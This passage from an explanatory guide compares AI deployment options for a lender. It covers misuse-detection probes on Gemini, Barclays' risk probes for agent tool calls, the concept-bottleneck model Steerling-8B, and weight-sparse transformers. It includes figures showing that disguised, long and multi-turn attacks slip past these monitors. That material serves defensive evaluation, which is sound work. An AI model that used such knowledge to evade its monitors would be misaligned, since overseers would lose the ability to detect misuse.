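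Google uses probes on Gemini to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. These probes look for misuse rather than mistakes by the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the research behind them. The table compares two of the probes tested in that paper against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same requests and gave its verdict in words.

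| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple averaging probe | Improved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Missed attacks in short requests | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long requests | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 13.5% | 63.3% | 26.3% |
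| Missed attacks that another model had disguised | 20.7% | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The simple probe averages its score over every token, so a short attack in a long text barely changes the average. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 9,980 score −1, the average is −0.99. Using the highest-scoring token instead would catch the attack, but a longer harmless text is more likely to contain a high-scoring token by chance, and one probe of this kind raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless requests. The improved probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

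Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. Gemini 2.5 Flash was still better than the probe at catching disguised attacks and attacks spread over several turns. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, fewer than 10% of requests, to the language model. This combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap.

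A second check can also make a probe usable when the probe raises too many false alarms. Suppose the lender sends its 1,094 alarms to another model, which confirms 90% of the real faults and 5% of the false alarms. About 136 alarms would remain, 63% of them correct, but the lender would miss another 9 or 10 faults. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which the lender would have to test.

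### The Barclays method

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), both quantitative analysts at Barclays, apply probes to a problem closer to a bank's own work. They study agents that call tools, for example to fetch market data or place a trade. One probe predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and another predicts whether the tool call will be low, medium or high risk. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, describes the system as a research setup, so the work is not evidence of live use.

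The study covers GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, which are both mid-sized and come from different developers, so it cannot isolate the effect of size. On GPT-OSS, the probes for tool need made these errors:

| Probe reads | Missed steps that needed a tool | False alarms on other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 267 of 1,027 (26%) | 225 of 966 (23%) |
| Raw activations | 183 of 1,002 (18%) | 170 of 933 (18%) |

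The plain probe was also more accurate on Gemma. On a different benchmark without retraining, each type of probe did better on one of the two models.

Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse autoencoder version because a reviewer can see which features led to a warning. How much this helps depends on the features. For Gemma, the top five features behind the risk score were all about passwords and accounts, which makes sense for a tool call that might log in somewhere. The top five for GPT-OSS included one labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", which would be of little use to a reviewer.

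The risk probe was 90.3% accurate on GPT-OSS, but a program that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8%, because 876 of the 987 test calls were low-risk. The probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and wrongly rated 20 of the other 918 as high-risk, so 71% of its high-risk alarms were correct. If only one call in 1,000 were high-risk, about 3% of its high-risk alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

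The probe can also fail on unfamiliar tools. In a trading example from the second benchmark, it correctly assigned a high risk score to a trade order, but it also assigned an 84% probability of being high-risk to a request to view account information.

A bank could screen for risky calls more simply, with ordinary software. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels by looking for keywords in the tools' names, so the software could check for the same keywords once the agent has written a call, and hold risky calls for approval before they run. Like the lender's rule for savings banks, this works with closed models and is easy to audit.

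A rule of that kind can't catch an agent that should have called a tool and didn't, because there is no call to inspect. GPT-OSS made this mistake on 34.2% of the steps that needed a tool, and the sparse autoencoder probe flagged about three-quarters of those cases. The probe may therefore help when, for example, an agent quotes a share price from memory instead of looking it up. But a second model that reads the conversation might notice the omission too, and Tatsat and Shater compare their probes only with each other. Barclays would need to run the probe and a second model on the same steps, and compare their misses and false alarms, to know whether the activations are worth reading.

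## Choosing between a small, a large and an interpretable-by-design model

The lender could choose a model whose developers made explanation part of the training, rather than explain one that nobody designed for that purpose. In February, Guide Labs announced one such model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), with 8 billion parameters and open weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it.

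The design extends the *concept bottleneck*, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classification models in 2020. A model with a concept bottleneck first predicts concepts that a person can name, such as "irregular income" or "recent default", and then computes its answer from those predictions. No list of named concepts covers everything in ordinary text, so Steerling-8B adds two further channels. Just before the model scores the possible tokens, it writes its internal state as

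$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

Here *k̂* is a weighted sum of directions for labelled concepts, of which there are 33,732. The second term, *û*, is a similar sum for about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model formed during training, and *ε* is a residual containing whatever the two sums leave out. For each token, the model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts. The last step, which turns the state into token scores, is linear, so the score of any token *y* splits in the same way:

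$$\text{score}(y) = w_y \cdot \hat k + w_y \cdot \hat u + w_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

where *w_y* is the list of parameters for that token, and each dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With invented numbers, the score for "loan" on the "Northway" record might split like this:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Labelled concept "consumer credit" | +2.4 |
| Labelled concept "standing orders" | +0.5 |
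| Labelled concept "savings accounts" | −0.9 |
| All unlabelled concepts | +1.3 |
| Residual | +0.4 |
| Total score | 3.7 |

An engineer could see immediately that "consumer credit" contributed most and that removing it would lower the score to 1.3. With an ordinary model, the engineer needed patching and a feature dictionary to reach the same hypothesis.

The split is always exact because the residual is defined as whatever remains. Random directions with random labels would also add up to the right total, so exactness is no evidence that the labels are right or that the labelled concepts matter. The split also does not explain why the layers below activated "consumer credit" for a savings bank. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

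### Where the labels come from

Guide Labs had another language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a small classifier to label the whole training corpus. Steerling-8B then learned to predict these labels while it learned to predict text.

To test the labels, the company showed raters the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, raters judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that they were incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the machine-written names scored higher for fit with the words than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). Most labels are probably reasonable, but the lender would have to check the ones it relies on.

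The lender also can't add a concept, because Guide Labs fixed the list before training. About 38% of the concepts are scientific. If the list has no concept that separates savings banks from loan companies, that distinction has to pass through the unlabelled concepts or the residual.

### What improved with scale

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module across three orders of magnitude of compute, then compared them on four measures of interpretability. All four improved as compute grew, both in models that generate text from left to right and in diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model.

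| Measure | Improved mainly with | Steerling-8B, base | Steerling-8B, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts (lower is better) | Parameters | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts (lower is better) | Parameters | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of token scores that comes from concepts | Both | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between a concept's top words and its label, out of 5 | Training text | 3.77 | 3.81 |

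Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents this as the reverse of the usual expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. But the result only concerns how well the concept module works in models that have one, and no model in the study has more than 8 billion parameters. The smallest models may also have been at a disadvantage, because the list of concepts has a fixed size. In a model with 10 million parameters outside the module, the module makes up about 89% of all parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

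Guide Labs chose all four measures, and it sells access to the model. The third measure is the easiest to misread, because it counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together. In the invented example, concepts supply 3.3 of the 3.7 points, or 89%, which is close to the published figure, but labelled concepts supply only 2.0 points, or 54%. If labelled concepts supplied 0.3 points and unlabelled ones 3.0, the third measure would still be 89%.

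Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, nearly doubled the overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts. Madsen and colleagues suggest a reason but have not confirmed it. Most deployers would want the instruction-trained version.

### What can pass through the unlabelled channel

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) explains that when designers add unlabelled activations to a bottleneck, the final predictor can use any information those activations carry. Labelled concepts can leak information too, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. In a credit model, a concept labelled "part-time work" might also encode gender, and an auditor who read the list of contributions would find nothing wrong.

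Guide Labs' training penalises only linear overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts. The company kept the residual because removing it entirely reduced the model's ability too much in trials.

Engineers can name an unlabelled concept by looking at the words it makes more likely. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding concepts for British spelling and typing errors this way. On the company's measure of coherence, unlabelled concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30 and labelled ones 0.35 to 0.45. These names have the same weakness as the labels on sparse autoencoder features, and the lender would have to test them by intervening on the concepts.

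### The gap in ability

The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% lower in relative terms than the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size. Each of those six used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The best of them, OLMo 2 7B, scored 67.3%.

The gap is wider for the instruction-trained version, which averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, 26% lower than the 45.4% average for five peers. The peers are themselves older models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3.

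Steerling-8B's lower scores are only partly due to its interpretable design. When Madsen and colleagues compared models that differed only in the concept module, the module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with compute. Steerling-8B also had less training than its peers, and its developers report two mistakes, masking too much of the text late in training and using data with little mathematics or code. A deployer who chooses the model today still has to accept the lower scores.

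### An outside test

The clearest independent evidence comes from medicine. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B and the ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard such as an overdose. Steerling-8B caught 51 of the hazards and Qwen caught 65. The researchers then tried to correct the misses by changing the models' internals:

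| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: switch off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise sparse autoencoder features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steer towards the activations of caught hazards | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling-8B figures cover only the messages that a doctor wrote for the study. Changing hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. The best result came from switching hazard concepts off, which is odd because a model that used them as labelled should catch more hazards with them on. Both findings fit a general disturbance of the model better than a targeted repair.

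The test put Steerling-8B at a disadvantage by comparing its base version with a Qwen model that had instruction training. Guide Labs had not yet released an instruction-trained Steerling-8B. Basu and colleagues also attribute the failure to nearly all concept activations being close to zero (99.92% were below 0.01). That may simply reflect the design, since a model that uses 32 of 33,732 labelled concepts leaves 99.9% of them unused.

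The steering result for Qwen is probably inflated, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same 144 cases they tested it on. A probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless messages with a score of 98.2%, where guessing gets 50%. However, 132 of the 200 doctor-written messages were hazards, compared with 12 of the 200 real ones, so a probe that detected only who wrote the message would score about 83%.

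Guide Labs' own steering tests are more favourable, but they don't show that steering works better than prompting. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of a concept with the quality of the text, the model scored 1.15 with steering after extra training to improve steering. Naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before that training.

### Models with most weights set to zero

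OpenAI researchers have tried to make the computation itself readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained with all but their largest weights set to zero after every step. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

The team tested these models on 20 simple Python tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than the part that remained in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

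In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP computes two values, one that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the output. The full circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, joined by 9 weights.

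Another circuit detects whether a list is inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause an error. It did, and the same kind of input also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts an unseen failure is much better evidence than one that only fits known cases, and is what a deployer would most want for its own model.

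Weight-sparse models take far too much compute and labour to be a practical choice for deployers today. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of equal ability, both to train and to run. Researchers explained three circuits by hand, each of which took one person about a day, and they had picked those circuits because they looked simple. Keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

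*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual weights in weight-sparse models have their own meaning, unlike those in ordinary models. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a weight-sparse model but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both more capable and easier to interpret.

### Letting a readable rule decide

The lender can get much of the intended benefit of a concept bottleneck without a special model. According to Basu and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper that high-stakes decisions need models that are interpretable in themselves, instead of explanations added afterwards. A language model with billions of parameters can't meet that standard, but the lender can use it just to extract facts from documents, then make the decision with a rule or scorecard that people can read.

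The lender's first system already worked roughly this way. A stricter version would have four parts:

1. The language model fills in a fixed form, with fields such as monthly salary, rent and loan repayments. For each field it cites the bank records it used, and it may answer "not found".
2. Ordinary software checks that the cited records exist and that the amounts add up.
3. The scorecard receives the form and nothing else.
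4. A person reviews any form with missing fields or failed checks.

This is a concept bottleneck made from separate programs, and it has no unlabelled channel. An auditor can recalculate any decision using the form and a pocket calculator. If the applicant disputes a field, the lender can show the records it came from.

A badly chosen field can still carry unintended information into the scorecard. If the form asks the language model to rate the applicant's "financial reliability" from 1 to 10, the model makes most of the decision and the scorecard only passes it on. Each field should therefore have a value that two people reading the same records would agree on.

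The chance of an extraction error also grows with the number of fields. If a decision uses six fields and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all six are right only 94% of the time. Many of those errors would not change the decision, but the lender has to measure how many would. A scorecard also can't use information that the form has no field for, such as a letter explaining a missed payment. The lender could add a field for it or send such cases to a person.

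### A procedure for choosing

A deployer can settle most of the choice with four questions, in this order:

1. **Can a rule decide?** If so, use the language model only for extraction. The reasons for each decision then come from the rule, whichever model fills in the form.
2. **Is the task narrow enough for a small model to match a large one?** If so, the small model is usually the better choice, because it costs less to run, test and repair.
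3. **Does anyone need the weights?** If not, a closed model remains an option.
4. **Who will do the analysis?** If nobody will, the ability to inspect activations has no value, and the choice should depend on accuracy, cost and control of the version.

Only a test on the deployer's own records can answer the second question. Suppose the lender runs both models on 2,000 labelled records. The small model alone is wrong on 32 and the large one alone on 28, so the small model's error rate is 0.2 percentage points higher. The margin of error is about

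$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.016 + 0.014}{2000}} \approx 0.76 \text{ points}$$

The small model could therefore be up to 0.96 percentage points worse, or 960 extra errors per 100,000 decisions. If that is too many, the lender needs more records before it treats the models as equal. The sample should also include enough rare and difficult cases, where a large model is most likely to do better.

A deployer can meet most regulatory demands without access to the model's weights, but it needs them to patch, steer or probe the model that makes the decisions, or to be sure of running the same version years later. A 70-billion-parameter open model meets these needs as well as an 8-billion-parameter one, but costs more.

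Staff time is often the deciding factor in choosing a model. If its tracing succeeded as often as Anthropic's attribution graphs do, a lender with 50 disputed outputs a month would need 200 to 400 hours to explain them all, more than one person working full time could do. The lender would do better to group the disputes by likely cause and trace one or two from each group.

### How much tracing has to achieve

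If the large model is more accurate, engineers have to trace and prevent enough of the small model's errors to make up the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lender makes 100,000 decisions, and the small model is wrong 4% of the time and the large one 2%. If the lender can trace and prevent a quarter of the small model's 4,000 errors, 3,000 remain, which is still more than the large model's 2,000.

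To break even, the lender would have to prevent half of the small model's errors. It can usually prevent some of the large model's errors as well, for example with a rule about savings banks. If *e_S* and *e_L* are the two error rates and *t* is the share of the large model's errors that the lender prevents, the share it must prevent in the small model is

$$s = 1 - (1 - t)\,\frac{e_L}{e_S}$$

| Small model's error rate | Large model's error rate | Break-even share if *t* is 0 | Break-even share if *t* is 25% |
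|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 50% | 63% |
| 3% | 2% | 33% | 50% |
| 2.2% | 2% | 9% | 32% |
| 2% | 2% | 0% | 25% |

Preventing half of all errors would be remarkable. The best intervention on Qwen in the medical test corrected 19 of 79 misses but broke 4 correct detections, so it reduced misses by a net 15, or 19%. Fine-tuning or an outside rule might achieve more, but a rule would also work on the large model and so raise *t* as well.

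The target is harder to reach because the lender can't prevent an error before it has found the cause. If finding and fixing the causes takes until the 40,000th decision, the small model will already have made 1,600 errors. At the same rate, it would make another 2,400 in the remaining 60,000 decisions, and the lender would have to prevent 83% of those to finish with 2,000.

A repair can also create new errors. If it wrongly changes 300 other decisions, the lender that started with 4,000 errors has to prevent 2,300 of them, or 58%, to break even.

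Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. The lender might reasonably prefer 3,000 errors that it can detect and reverse within a day to 2,000 that customers discover months later. It should then compare total harm by assigning a cost to each kind of error. The comparison can also include the money the small model saves, which could pay for more people to review doubtful cases.

Traceability is therefore a good reason to choose a small model when the two error rates are close. When the large model makes half as many errors, the lender should normally choose the large model and put its effort into the form, the scorecard and the logs.

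### The options side by side

A concept-trained model has practical limits beyond accuracy. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the page for version 0.1.0 of the model's software, the model needs about 18 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on one graphics card. That version includes neither fine-tuning code nor the tool for finding similar training passages. The company provides the weights for research and evaluation, so a lender would have to ask about commercial use. The model also needs its own software instead of the standard library for running open models, so the deterministic modes of common serving programs may not work with it.

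The small model in the table is an ordinary one with about 8 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B. The table's tools for open models are the ones Neuronpedia lists.

| | Self-hosted small model | Self-hosted 70B model | Closed frontier model | Concept-trained model (Steerling-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Weights and all activations; one graphics card | Weights and all activations; several graphics cards | Input and output text, sometimes token probabilities | Weights, activations and concept contributions; one graphics card |
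| **Available tools** | Patching, probes, several public feature dictionaries | Patching and probes; few public dictionaries | Changed inputs and reruns; a separate open model can check the text | Exact split of each score by concept; scores for input words; labels need checking |
| **Repeatability** | High with a fixed version and deterministic serving | Also achievable, but harder across several cards | The provider controls the version and the hardware; the customer can only estimate how often an error recurs | Accepts a fixed seed; no published tests under load |
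| **Repair** | Prompts, outside rules, steering, adapters; full fine-tuning on a few chips | The same, but full fine-tuning needs at least fourteen 80 GB chips | Prompts, outside rules, and the provider's fine-tuning service if there is one | Prompts, outside rules and concept steering, which failed in the medical test; no fine-tuning code in version 0.1.0 |
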